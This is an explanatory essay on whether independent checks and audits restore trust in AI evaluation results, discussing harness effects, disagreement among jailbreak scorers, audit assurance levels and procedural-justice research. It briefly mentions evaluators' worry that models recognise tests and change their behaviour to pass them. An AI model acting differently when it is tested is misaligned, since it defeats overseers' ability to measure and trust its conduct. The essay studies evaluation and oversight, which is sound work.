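# Does independent verification restore trust in AI evaluation results when the evaluator's impartiality is doubted?

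## What an AI evaluation result claims, and what it means to doubt the evaluator

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, usually by giving it a set of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Some evaluations measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad conduct, such as lying or helping with a crime. The companies that build models run many of these tests themselves and report the results in a "system card" published with a new model. Government institutes, universities, non-profit groups and private firms run others, often with access that the company grants them.

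Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model, customers to decide whether to buy it, and regulators to decide whether to step in. Many of them also suspect that whoever ran the test wanted a particular answer, and the usual remedy is to bring in someone else. Executives of six technology companies signed a White House document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Whether a second party's confirmation does, or should, make doubters accept a result depends a good deal on what they doubt.

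### The claims inside one score

An evaluator might report, for example, that "model M refused 98% of 500 dangerous requests", which means 490 refusals and 10 failures. To accept this result, a reader has to accept at least five separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

One claim is that the evaluator tested the model the reader cares about. A name like "Model M" often covers several versions. A developer may test an early version and release a later one, or compress the released version to make it cheaper to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, therefore has developers list the versions they tested and name the version behind each score. Products also change after release. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues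 warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The result also depends on the 500 requests, which somebody wrote or picked, perhaps from a longer list. If they were crude, or if the developer had trained M on them, 98% is not much of an achievement. A score can also be too low. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), point to harmless test prompts labelled "harmful", which can lead to a model losing marks for answering a question it had good reason to answer.

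The evaluator also has to run the model through a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and budget that surround it during the test. The harness can greatly affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under different limits on the length of its answers. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the short limit cut off almost every response before the model reached an answer. On a refusal test, a short limit could make a model look safer than it is, because the scorer would find nothing dangerous in replies cut off after a polite preamble.

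That example is extreme, but ordinary choices also affect scores. In a 2026 study that Verma cites, Pape and colleagues changed only the engine (the program that runs the model), and the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its refusals) changed by 8.9 percentage points. For long tasks in which a model uses tools, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding benchmark on which one model scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. Six leading models run in a single harness differed by only 4.9 points.

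The result also depends on how responses are scored, which is easy to overlook because "refused" sounds obvious. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic scorers from published research to saved responses from two models. On the same 520 responses from one model, one scorer counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%. Carried over to model M, that is roughly the gap between 98% and 92%. Those two scorers also produced opposite rankings of which model was more vulnerable.

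Some of the disagreement between scorers was plain error, as when one flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of failure. A scorer that checks only for refusal phrases counts an obvious joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as a successful attack, although a human reader may think it harmless. Wan and colleagues took their reference labels from one person, so the labels cannot establish which scorer was right, but the differences between scorers do not depend on those labels. They also reviewed 76 papers in this line of research, of which five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

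The last claim, often left unstated, is that the 98% supports a broader conclusion, such as that M is safe to release or safer than a rival. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network with ten members, distinguishes two questions about such conclusions. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity concerns whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The guidance does not cover refusal tests, but both questions apply to them reasonably well. Five hundred single requests in English may poorly represent an attacker who keeps trying. Evaluators who spoke to NPR also worried that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

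### Who is involved

The developer builds the model. The evaluator runs the first test and reports the result. A funder provides money or other resources for the work. The verifier, a second party, checks the result. The audience is everyone who has to decide whether to accept it: customers, rivals, researchers, regulators, and the public.

The developer is very often its own evaluator, which Brundage and colleagues describe as companies "checking their own homework". *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), grants that insiders have better access to the relevant material, but notes that organizations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would.

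The developer can also be a funder without paying the evaluator money. NPR reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose to place evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to anyone who supplies the model access, computing power or money on which an evaluator depends. A verifier can also be part of the audience for a result, as when a rival company re-runs a test or a regulator does its own checking.

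### Four kinds of check

The smallest check is to re-score saved transcripts. The verifier takes the 500 recorded exchanges and judges again which replies were refusals. This takes little effort and needs no access to the model, but it tests only the scoring. The verifier still has to trust that the transcripts came from model M and that nobody dropped unfavorable ones from a larger set of, say, 800.

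A re-run repeats the test on the same model with the same requests, harness and scoring rule, but collects new responses. If the score is again near 98%, the evaluator probably did not invent it or miscount, and the stated set-up does produce it. The verifier still needs some assurance that the developer is serving the same version as before. The verifier can't expect identical wording. Verma changed one low-level component inside a single engine and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. The parties therefore have to agree whether a match means the same words, the same verdict on each request or the same total. A re-run also repeats any weaknesses in the original test, such as requests that are too easy or a scorer that makes mistakes.

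Replication means testing the same claim with a fresh test or method. The verifier might write 500 new requests, or use another harness, and see whether M still refuses nearly all of them. This checks the choice of requests and part of the interpretation. With a sample of this size, chance can shift the result slightly, so a replication at 97% would not contradict the first result. A replication at 80% clearly would, but the verifier might struggle to tell whether the first result was wrong or the second test measured something slightly different.

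In an audit, the verifier examines the records, procedures and controls behind the result against stated criteria. For model M, an auditor would want to know which version the logs show, who chose the requests, whether the developer's training staff had seen them, and how many times the evaluator ran the test before publishing this run. None of the smaller checks can reveal the number of earlier runs. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

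An audit examines more of how a result was produced than other checks do, but its conclusions are not necessarily more certain. An auditor who reads the logs without running the model depends on the logs being accurate. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to mean a review of a whole company that can include new tests. Even with this broader scope, they think an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company is not yet feasible.

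### Carelessness, bias and ties

A reader who distrusts the 98% may think the evaluator was careless or biased, and a check that resolves one doubt can leave the other unresolved. Suppose the evaluator's scorer counted every reply containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal, including replies that went on to help. Re-scoring the transcripts would settle that doubt about competence. Suppose instead that the evaluator picked requests M was bound to refuse. A re-run would again return 98%, and the doubt about bias would remain. Similarly, proof that the evaluator took no money from the developer would not fix a bad scorer.

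Organisations in the field distinguish impartiality from competence, at least in their publications. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists methodological independence and added expertise as separate benefits of outside assessment. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* names impartiality, competence and professionalism as distinct grounds for confidence in AI assessors.

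Impartiality means judging without favour to any outcome. Independence means having no ties, such as money, employment, ownership or control of access, that could sway a judgement. An evaluator with friends at the developer may still judge its model fairly, while a researcher with no such ties may be partial after building a career on finding fault with the company. Audiences look at ties largely because they cannot observe impartiality directly.

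Financial auditing has dealt with this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field. Here, independence "in fact" means that the ties are absent, and independence "in appearance" means that outsiders would think they are. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* uses "in fact" a little differently, to mean that the auditor's state of mind is unbiased. An auditor fails the rule's objective test for appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially. Suspicion that no fact could remove therefore doesn't count.

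The SEC also cites the Supreme Court's view that accounts must be accurate and that the public must perceive them as accurate. All of this concerns investors and company accounts, and readers of AI results may respond differently.

In AI, expertise and independence can be hard to find in one person. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An audience that insists on evaluators with no ties to the companies may have to accept less expertise.

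### What it would mean to restore trust

Trust is the audience's readiness to rely on a result, and a result is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that audit is properly linked to trust only because, done well, it can reveal who is trustworthy and who is not. On her account, an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. Opinion polls cannot establish trustworthiness, because they record where people place their trust, and those people may be wrong. The audience needs evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation in a form it can assess. A verifier can therefore fail by winning acceptance for a bad result or by leaving a sound one in doubt.

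"Restoring trust" could mean three things. The audience might come to believe the number, that M refused 490 of those 500 requests. It might believe the interpretation, that M reliably refuses dangerous requests in general. Or it might become willing to act, by buying the model or allowing its release. Any of these can happen without the others. A regulator can fully believe the 98% refusal rate and still block the model, because at that rate M would answer 20,000 of every million dangerous requests. A customer who urgently needs a model may buy M while believing little of what the evaluation claims.

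There are four competing views on what verification by a second party can achieve. The most hopeful is that confirmation by someone with no stake in the outcome is good evidence, and that doubters will accept it. The second is that verification will fail in practice because people who distrust the evaluator will also distrust the verifier. The third is that doubters are often right to remain unconvinced, since a verifier may share the evaluator's ties or repeat its flawed test. Supporters of the fourth would rather not rely on anyone's character, and want results that outsiders can check themselves using test plans registered in advance or cryptographic proofs.

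## The view that independent confirmation restores trust

People who hold the most hopeful view argue that independent confirmation removes the original reason for doubting a developer's result. When a developer that wants to sell model M reports a 98% refusal rate, readers discount the figure because they know the developer would have liked to report it whatever the test found. Someone with the right skills and nothing to gain from M's release has no reason to prefer 98% to 80%. If that person checks the result and also gets 98%, the only doubt left is the ordinary chance that two competent people both made a mistake.

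The view also relies on the verifier having a reputation to lose. Brundage and colleagues expect independence to create credibility because an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments. If an auditor passes a bad result and someone finds out, its next report is worth less. A developer has less at stake in a flattering test because its main business is selling the model. The auditor's incentive is strongest where mistakes come to light. False company accounts are often exposed when the money runs out, but a reported refusal rate that is six points too high might never lead to an incident that anyone traces back to the test.

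Supporters often compare independent verification to financial auditing. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, and that "independent institutions exist because the incentives are too important" to leave the judgement to those with the most at stake. The piece backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems against stated criteria.

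The US agency NTIA argued in March 2024 that independence is "crucial to sustain public trust" in the accuracy and integrity of evaluation results. It offered little evidence for this, citing a comment submitted by the security firm Trail of Bits but no study of public opinion. NTIA didn't treat independence as sufficient. It also wanted auditors to disclose their scope and methods so that readers could understand and compare their findings.

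Some states have since written the idea into law. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verification organizations, but no company has to use one.

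### What an auditor would examine

The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) sets out how this could work in practice. It aims to give outsiders, including people who are strongly sceptical of AI companies, "justified confidence" in those companies' safety claims. Several of its authors work for organisations that could do the auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and one works for Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs. That doesn't make them wrong, but anyone who discounts developers' claims because of their stake has the same reason to consider the authors' stake in auditing.

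Their audits cover a whole company because a narrower audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the risk. A company may run many versions of a model, including some for its own staff and some with fewer restrictions for particular customers. An auditor who correctly finds that the public version is well controlled has learned little about the others. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still help with them when other software splits the job into small steps. Good safeguards on a public product also stop mattering if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and runs the model without those safeguards.

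The auditor would therefore examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance together. Hardware matters because unexplained computing power may point to a model the company has not disclosed. Governance includes who makes safety decisions, who writes the documents the auditor reads, and what pressures those people are under. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

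### What each level of assurance supports

Since few audits could examine all of this in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" so readers know how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a little internal information | Outside testers found no glaring problem, such as a reliable ability to help with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's statements may be false, and testers may miss abilities that take skill to bring out |
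| 2: moderate | Several months or more; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced company tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware |
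| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen, unknown flaws in cryptography |

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters a good deal for the 98% result. At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for which model it is testing and what other tests the company has run. At level 2, the auditor checks that the tested model is the one on sale, and has a fair chance of catching a company that published only its favourable results. That would address the suspicion that the developer picked its best run.

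A level 2 audit would not satisfy a reader who thinks the developer would falsify its logs, because auditors at that level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues accept that when the stakes are very high, even level 3 would not be enough for a very sceptical party who expects the company to exploit any opening. Only level 4 is meant for such a party, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying compliance with arms control treaties.

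In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already possible, and they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000–$600,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. So the audits they recommend now would mostly help readers who think a developer might be careless or selective, and would do much less for those who think it might lie.

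Brundage and colleagues draw heavily on other industries to argue that people will believe audits. Makers of consumer goods pay laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories for certification when customers avoid products without it. Financial auditors show that outsiders can inspect a company's secrets and publish conclusions that investors use. They also cite failures, including the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, to illustrate what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues still support auditing, but with strict rules on money and conflicts of interest.

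They also argue that, without outside checks, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. A customer who cannot tell the two apart has no reason to pay more for the careful developer's model. An audit that only the careful developer could pass would let customers distinguish them.

There is some direct evidence from AI that outside testers find real problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the US found safety issues in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. This is a good reason to have outside testers, but we can't tell from it whether anyone who distrusted the developers changed their mind.

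### What the polls asked

Supporters also cite opinion polls. Kalkar and colleagues, for example, present several as signs of growing public demand for independent evaluation.

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports on 2,036 interviews with Americans in August and September 2025, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The survey asked how much people trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". For independent subject matter experts, 22% answered "a lot" and 34% "some", which add up to the 56% that supporters quote.

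That figure looks less impressive beside the others in the same survey. Respondents rated each group separately, and 50% also trusted the technology companies that develop AI. Among Republicans, experts led the companies by one point, 56% to 55%. The gap was clearer with federal agencies, which 42% trusted. The question also concerned guardrails in general, and a person could trust experts to propose sensible rules without an opinion on whether they can verify a test score.

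Another Fathom report, *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO framework and 17% a negative one. Its published summary doesn't include the survey question. The question's wording probably mattered a lot, because most respondents would have known of IVOs only from the description they had just heard.

Fathom is not a neutral pollster on this subject because it wants a particular policy to succeed. It calls IVOs a key component of its governance work, and in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom says that he and his colleagues there developed the model. The group does not, however, have the tie that people usually worry about, since it takes no donations from AI companies.

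Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even broader support for a related idea. In the survey of 1,202 US adults, conducted in late September 2026 with a margin of error of 3.5 points, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. Mentioning this drawback makes the result more persuasive, since it is easy to support safety when it appears to have none. But an independent standard is different from an independent test, because a company could meet a standard that outsiders wrote and still do all the testing itself.

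Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 US adults polled supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to disclose their safety test results.

These polls show that the public likes the idea of outside checks, but not that people would believe what the checkers report. Someone may want outside reviewers because they expect companies to lie, and still dismiss a review that clears a model. To test whether confirmation changes minds, researchers would have to show people the same result with and without it, as experimenters have done in other fields.

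### Two gold medals in July 2025

The best natural comparison in AI comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where two companies reported the same score but arranged the marking differently. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write full proofs, so markers have to decide how much credit a flawed or incomplete argument deserves. A gold medal in 2025 required 35 of the 42 points.

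On 19 July, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. Three former Olympiad medallists from outside the company had marked the proofs independently and then agreed on the scores. But OpenAI had recruited them, and they did not have the contest's official marking guidelines.

Google DeepMind announced on 21 July that an advanced version of its Gemini model had also solved five problems and scored 35. In this case the contest's own coordinators had graded the proofs by the criteria they use for the students' work, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed the score.

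Thang Luong, who led the Google DeepMind effort, objected to OpenAI's announcement. He argued that nobody could claim a medal without marking under the official guidelines, and noted that losing one point would turn gold into silver. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had delayed its own announcement because the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies to wait for independent verification and to let the students be recognised first. One of the coordinators wrote that colleagues found OpenAI's timing rude. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. The mathematician Terence Tao said more generally that he would not comment on self-reported AI results in competitions unless the companies had disclosed their methods beforehand.

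Some of this fits the view that independent confirmation restores trust fairly well. The two models had the same score, but the complaint about marking applied only to the one whose developer had chosen the markers. The complaint was reasonable because both scores were exactly on the threshold, so a slightly stricter marker could have changed the medal result.

But the most pointed version of that complaint came from a rival with its own stake. The companies also announced at different times and had dealt differently with the organisers, so some of the hostility to OpenAI may have had little to do with its markers. Nobody measured how many people believed either result. Both companies also published their proofs, so mathematicians who doubted the marking could judge the proofs themselves.

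The official confirmation was also limited. The organisers said that they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether humans had been involved, so someone who suspected that people had helped the model had the same grounds for doubting Google DeepMind's result as OpenAI's. A single uncontrolled comparison like this can show that the choice of marker gave critics something to object to, but not how much official marking increased belief in the result, or whether it would do the same for a safety test, where there is no proof to read.

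### What the view takes for granted

Confirmation restores trust only if the audience believes the verifier. In Fathom's own survey, 33% of respondents did not trust independent experts to ensure proper guardrails for AI. The argument that independent verifiers have no stake in the result gives these respondents little reason for trust if they think the experts have stakes too, or that companies choose experts who will agree with them.

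For independent confirmation to restore trust, the doubt also has to be about accuracy. If the Olympiad's coordinators had marked OpenAI's proofs, the complaint about the timing of OpenAI's announcement would have been just as strong. Similarly, a correct count of M's refusals will not reassure a critic who thinks M should not exist.

Finally, the verifier must have been able to report failure. The Olympiad's coordinators could have deducted a point, which would have denied Google DeepMind its gold. If a developer can drop an assessor who finds problems, or block an unfavourable report, the public will mostly see confirmations whether or not the developer's models are safe.

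## The views that it does not, or should not

Critics of the hopeful view often conflate two objections. The first is that confirmation will not change doubters' minds, because they distrust the evaluator's motives rather than its calculations. The second is that a check carried out on the developer's terms should not change anyone's mind, whether or not it would. A weak audit that convinced everybody would disprove the first objection but make the second more urgent.

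### Judging the process instead of the number

If a reader suspects that the developer of model M picked easy requests, she learns little from a re-run that also returns 98%. The re-run confirms the count, which she never doubted, but doesn't test whether the requests were chosen fairly.

Research on procedural justice, the study of when people regard a procedure as fair, may explain her reaction. It goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's 1975 work on courtroom disputes. According to *Organizational Justice*, they argued that people in a dispute see a procedure as fair when they can voice their concerns and so try to influence the outcome. Later researchers found that people often accept a decision that goes against their interests if they think the procedure was fair. In AI evaluation, the worry is that people may reject a correct result if they think the procedure was unfair.

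The psychologist Gerald Leventhal drew up the best-known list of conditions in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). He was concerned with how people share out resources, but researchers have since applied his conditions to science. In the version in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, people ask whether decision-makers restrain their own bias, give those affected accurate information, apply the same rules to everyone and over time, hear the people affected, allow mistakes to be corrected, and act ethically.

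For a test of M, bias suppression would mean guarding against the developer's interest in a good score. For example, an outsider might choose the 500 requests, or the people scoring the replies might not know whose model wrote them. Accuracy would mean telling readers which version the evaluator tested and how many times it ran the test. A developer would be consistent if it tested rivals' models with the same harness and scoring rule as its own, and kept the pass mark it used for its previous release.

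Voice would give people whom M might harm some say in what the test covers. For example, Kalkar and colleagues describe a scheme for testing whether disabled people can use AI tools, in which disabled people and disability rights advocates join the teams that try to make the tools fail. Correctability would let someone challenge the scorer for wrongly counting a reply as a refusal, and get the score changed. Ethicality concerns how the evaluator behaves during the test. A hacking test that had M attack companies without their consent would fail this condition, even if the score were accurate.

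A re-run that returns 98% mainly checks accuracy, and only part of it. If an outsider does the re-run, it also gives some protection against bias, because a developer that expects one has less reason to invent a score. But it doesn't show who chose the requests, whether rivals faced the same test, or what happens when someone finds a mistake.

Researchers' questions reflect this emphasis on conduct. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) turned Leventhal's conditions into seven statements about a group of research partners. People rated how far they agreed that the partners would, for example, listen to each other or hide findings that didn't suit them. Only one statement, about drawing on the best available evidence, comes close to addressing whether the research would be right. Besley and colleagues assume that people who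 lack the time or ability to judge a study use who took part as a shortcut. Most readers of a system card also lack the time or ability to judge the evaluations it reports.

### Whether the evaluator seems to care

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale, puts more weight on how people think an authority regards them. He says people want an authority to be neutral, have good intentions and respect their rights. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, he separates fair decision making, which covers voice and neutrality, from fair treatment, which covers trust and respect. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) describe the underlying idea that people take the fairness of a procedure as a sign of how good their relationship with the authority is.

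Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, used a nationally representative survey of Americans to compare two explanations of why fair procedure matters. People might value it because they think it leads to correct verdicts and just sentences, or for its own sake, because it shows them that they count. They found some support for the first, but the strongest effect of procedure on the courts' legitimacy was separate from beliefs about verdicts or sentences. That effect came mostly from whether people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about the public, and less from whether they thought judges were neutral and let people speak.

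If the same holds for AI, a completely neutral verifier could still win over few people who believe that nobody in the industry cares what happens to them. But Tyler and Sevier also found that believing courts established the truth separately added to the courts' legitimacy. This counts against the idea that confirming a number is useless to anyone who doubts the evaluator's motives. The comparison with AI is loose, because courts have power over the people who judge them and an AI evaluator usually has none over its readers. A survey also can't show that changing a procedure would change anyone's attitude.

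Procedural justice also has a known limit. People rely on fairness mainly when they are unsure of the right answer, and it persuades them much less when they see a clear moral answer. The usual references are Linda Skitka's work on moral conviction and Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist's on environmental risk. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* gives the example of a vehement anti-abortion activist, who is unlikely to accept a decision in favour of abortion as legitimate, whatever the procedure. Much the same applies to a critic who thinks M should not exist, or to someone who thinks safety testing is a pretext for holding the industry back and would dismiss a failing grade from even a fair evaluator.

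Fair procedure also seems to have more effect when people see the decision-maker as a member of their own group. This could be a problem for AI evaluation, where many qualified evaluators already know the companies' staff and, Kalkar and colleagues add, often share their ideas about AI risk. A reader who doesn't share those ideas may still see a verifier with no financial tie to the developer as a colleague of the people it is checking.

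### When the conclusion or the source is unwelcome

Some doubters may care more about the result than about the procedure. Motivated scepticism is people's tendency to demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike than for conclusions they would welcome.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) that people question unwelcome results more than welcome ones. They gave students a strip of paper that would supposedly react with saliva and reveal whether they lacked a certain enzyme. The enzyme was fictitious and the strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The students who got bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished, and more of them tested themselves again.

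Testing oneself again is a lot like asking for another re-run. A critic who expects M to be dangerous might want a second verifier after a 98% result but accept 80% at once. An investor in the developer might do the reverse. Asking for more evidence may be reasonable, but asking only when the result is unwelcome is a sign of bias. The students had no reason to suspect whoever designed the strip, however, so we can't infer from the experiment how much of the distrust of AI developers comes from this bias.

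Reactive devaluation is the tendency to discount a proposal because an adversary made it. While Ronald Reagan was president, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

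Suppose the developer of M offers to let a particular auditor inspect the model. Critics may conclude that the developer would not have offered unless the audit was harmless to it. They might have welcomed the same audit by the same auditor if a consumer group had proposed it. Their suspicion is partly reasonable, since an offer is evidence of what the developer expects to gain. The experiment also concerned a plan that people could like or dislike, so it applies more directly to the offer of an audit than to the auditor's later findings.

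Each of these explanations suggests a different remedy. If doubters care about procedure, better procedures should win some of them over. If they dislike the conclusion, better procedures will achieve little. If they are reacting to the developer's name, having someone else propose and commission the check might help, even if nothing else changed.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing distrustful people a result with and without independent confirmation, while varying whether the result favoured the developer and who requested the check. If confirmation clearly increased acceptance, even of results these people disliked, the claim that it cannot persuade doubters would be wrong. Experiments on election audits and industry-funded health research have tested parts of this.

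### Credit that a check has not earned

None of those experiments could answer the objection about merit, because someone who thinks an audit is worthless will be alarmed to learn that it persuades people.

Critics warn of "audit-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies make cosmetic changes to look kinder to the environment. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) applies the term to inadequate audits that give false assurance, letting a company get credit for good conduct without doing the work.

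One of its examples is a privacy assessment of Google. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring a company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme, which compares the company with its own goals rather than a standard set by someone else. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance. During the period it covered, courts had ruled against the company several times, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping laws. The assessor could have done everything correctly and still reassured the public about the wrong thing.

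Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, found similar problems among companies that sell software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics helped frame the auditors' questions in a "cooperative audit". HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled both its scope and the public communication of its results. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer of M could similarly limit an audit to single requests in English and then announce that M had passed an independent audit.

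Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company's check on itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and faces few consequences afterwards.

They also make a case for outsiders, such as regulators, academics, journalists and campaigners, who have no contract with the company. Their best example is NIST, the US standards agency, which has nothing to sell. For years, NIST regularly tested face recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after *Gender Shades*, an audit by the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Repeating NIST's earlier tests would probably have confirmed their results and missed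 the problem, because the fault was in what the agency had chosen to measure.

### How capture could happen without bribery

An industry "captures" its overseers when it gains control of the bodies that are supposed to check it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this has begun in AI evaluation, and the process they describe can happen without any evaluator being dishonest.

The leading companies hold the models, logs and data that a thorough evaluation requires, so they largely decide what is evaluated, who evaluates it, and what the public hears about it. The institutions that could push back, such as bodies that set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes, are new or do not exist yet. Without them, the companies' way of working becomes the norm. Kalkar and colleagues see the 2026 agreements to place evaluators inside AI companies as an early sign of this.

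The companies' priorities then start to determine what counts as a risk. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that unfairly rejects job applicants would never meet that threshold. An evaluator could therefore have no ties to any developer, do excellent work, and still spend its time on the questions that developers find most important.

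The four people who make this argument all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and between them they also work for two other organisations in the field. They want evaluation to cover the many businesses that use AI as well as the few that build it, which would create more work for evaluators.

An organisation can also take part in an evaluation without having any control over it, as Adan and colleagues describe. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and was credited as a co-author. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, so control lay with other governments rather than with a company, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. A reader who saw Kenya's name on the report might take it as extra confirmation of the scores, although there is no evidence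 that Kenya could have repeated the test.

Adan and colleagues also draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's idea of "structural capture". Researchers who depend on a company's resources may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody at the company asks them to. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the questions that researchers decided not to ask.

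### Whether a weak check is better than none

The simplest reply is that a flawed check can still catch mistakes. A verifier whom the developer chose, paid and supervised might still discover that the scorer had counted harmful replies as refusals. Society also relies heavily on such checks. Raji and colleagues surveyed ten American third-party audit schemes, and in six of them, including safety testing of children's products, organic labelling and company accounts, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor.

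Their survey also shows a limit to this reply. In all six, auditors need accreditation from an official body, and nearly all the schemes surveyed have specific standards to audit against. Kalkar and colleagues say that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators. The record of toy testing is therefore a good argument for building such institutions, but a weaker one for trusting AI audits in the meantime.

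Another reply is that refusing every check a developer permits would leave outsiders with almost nothing. This is true of some questions, since only the company can reveal how many unpublished tests it ran or how an unreleased model behaves. Working without permission can also be risky. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. But once M is on sale, anyone with an account can send it 500 requests of their own, so critics who reject official audits would lose a lot of information but not all of it.

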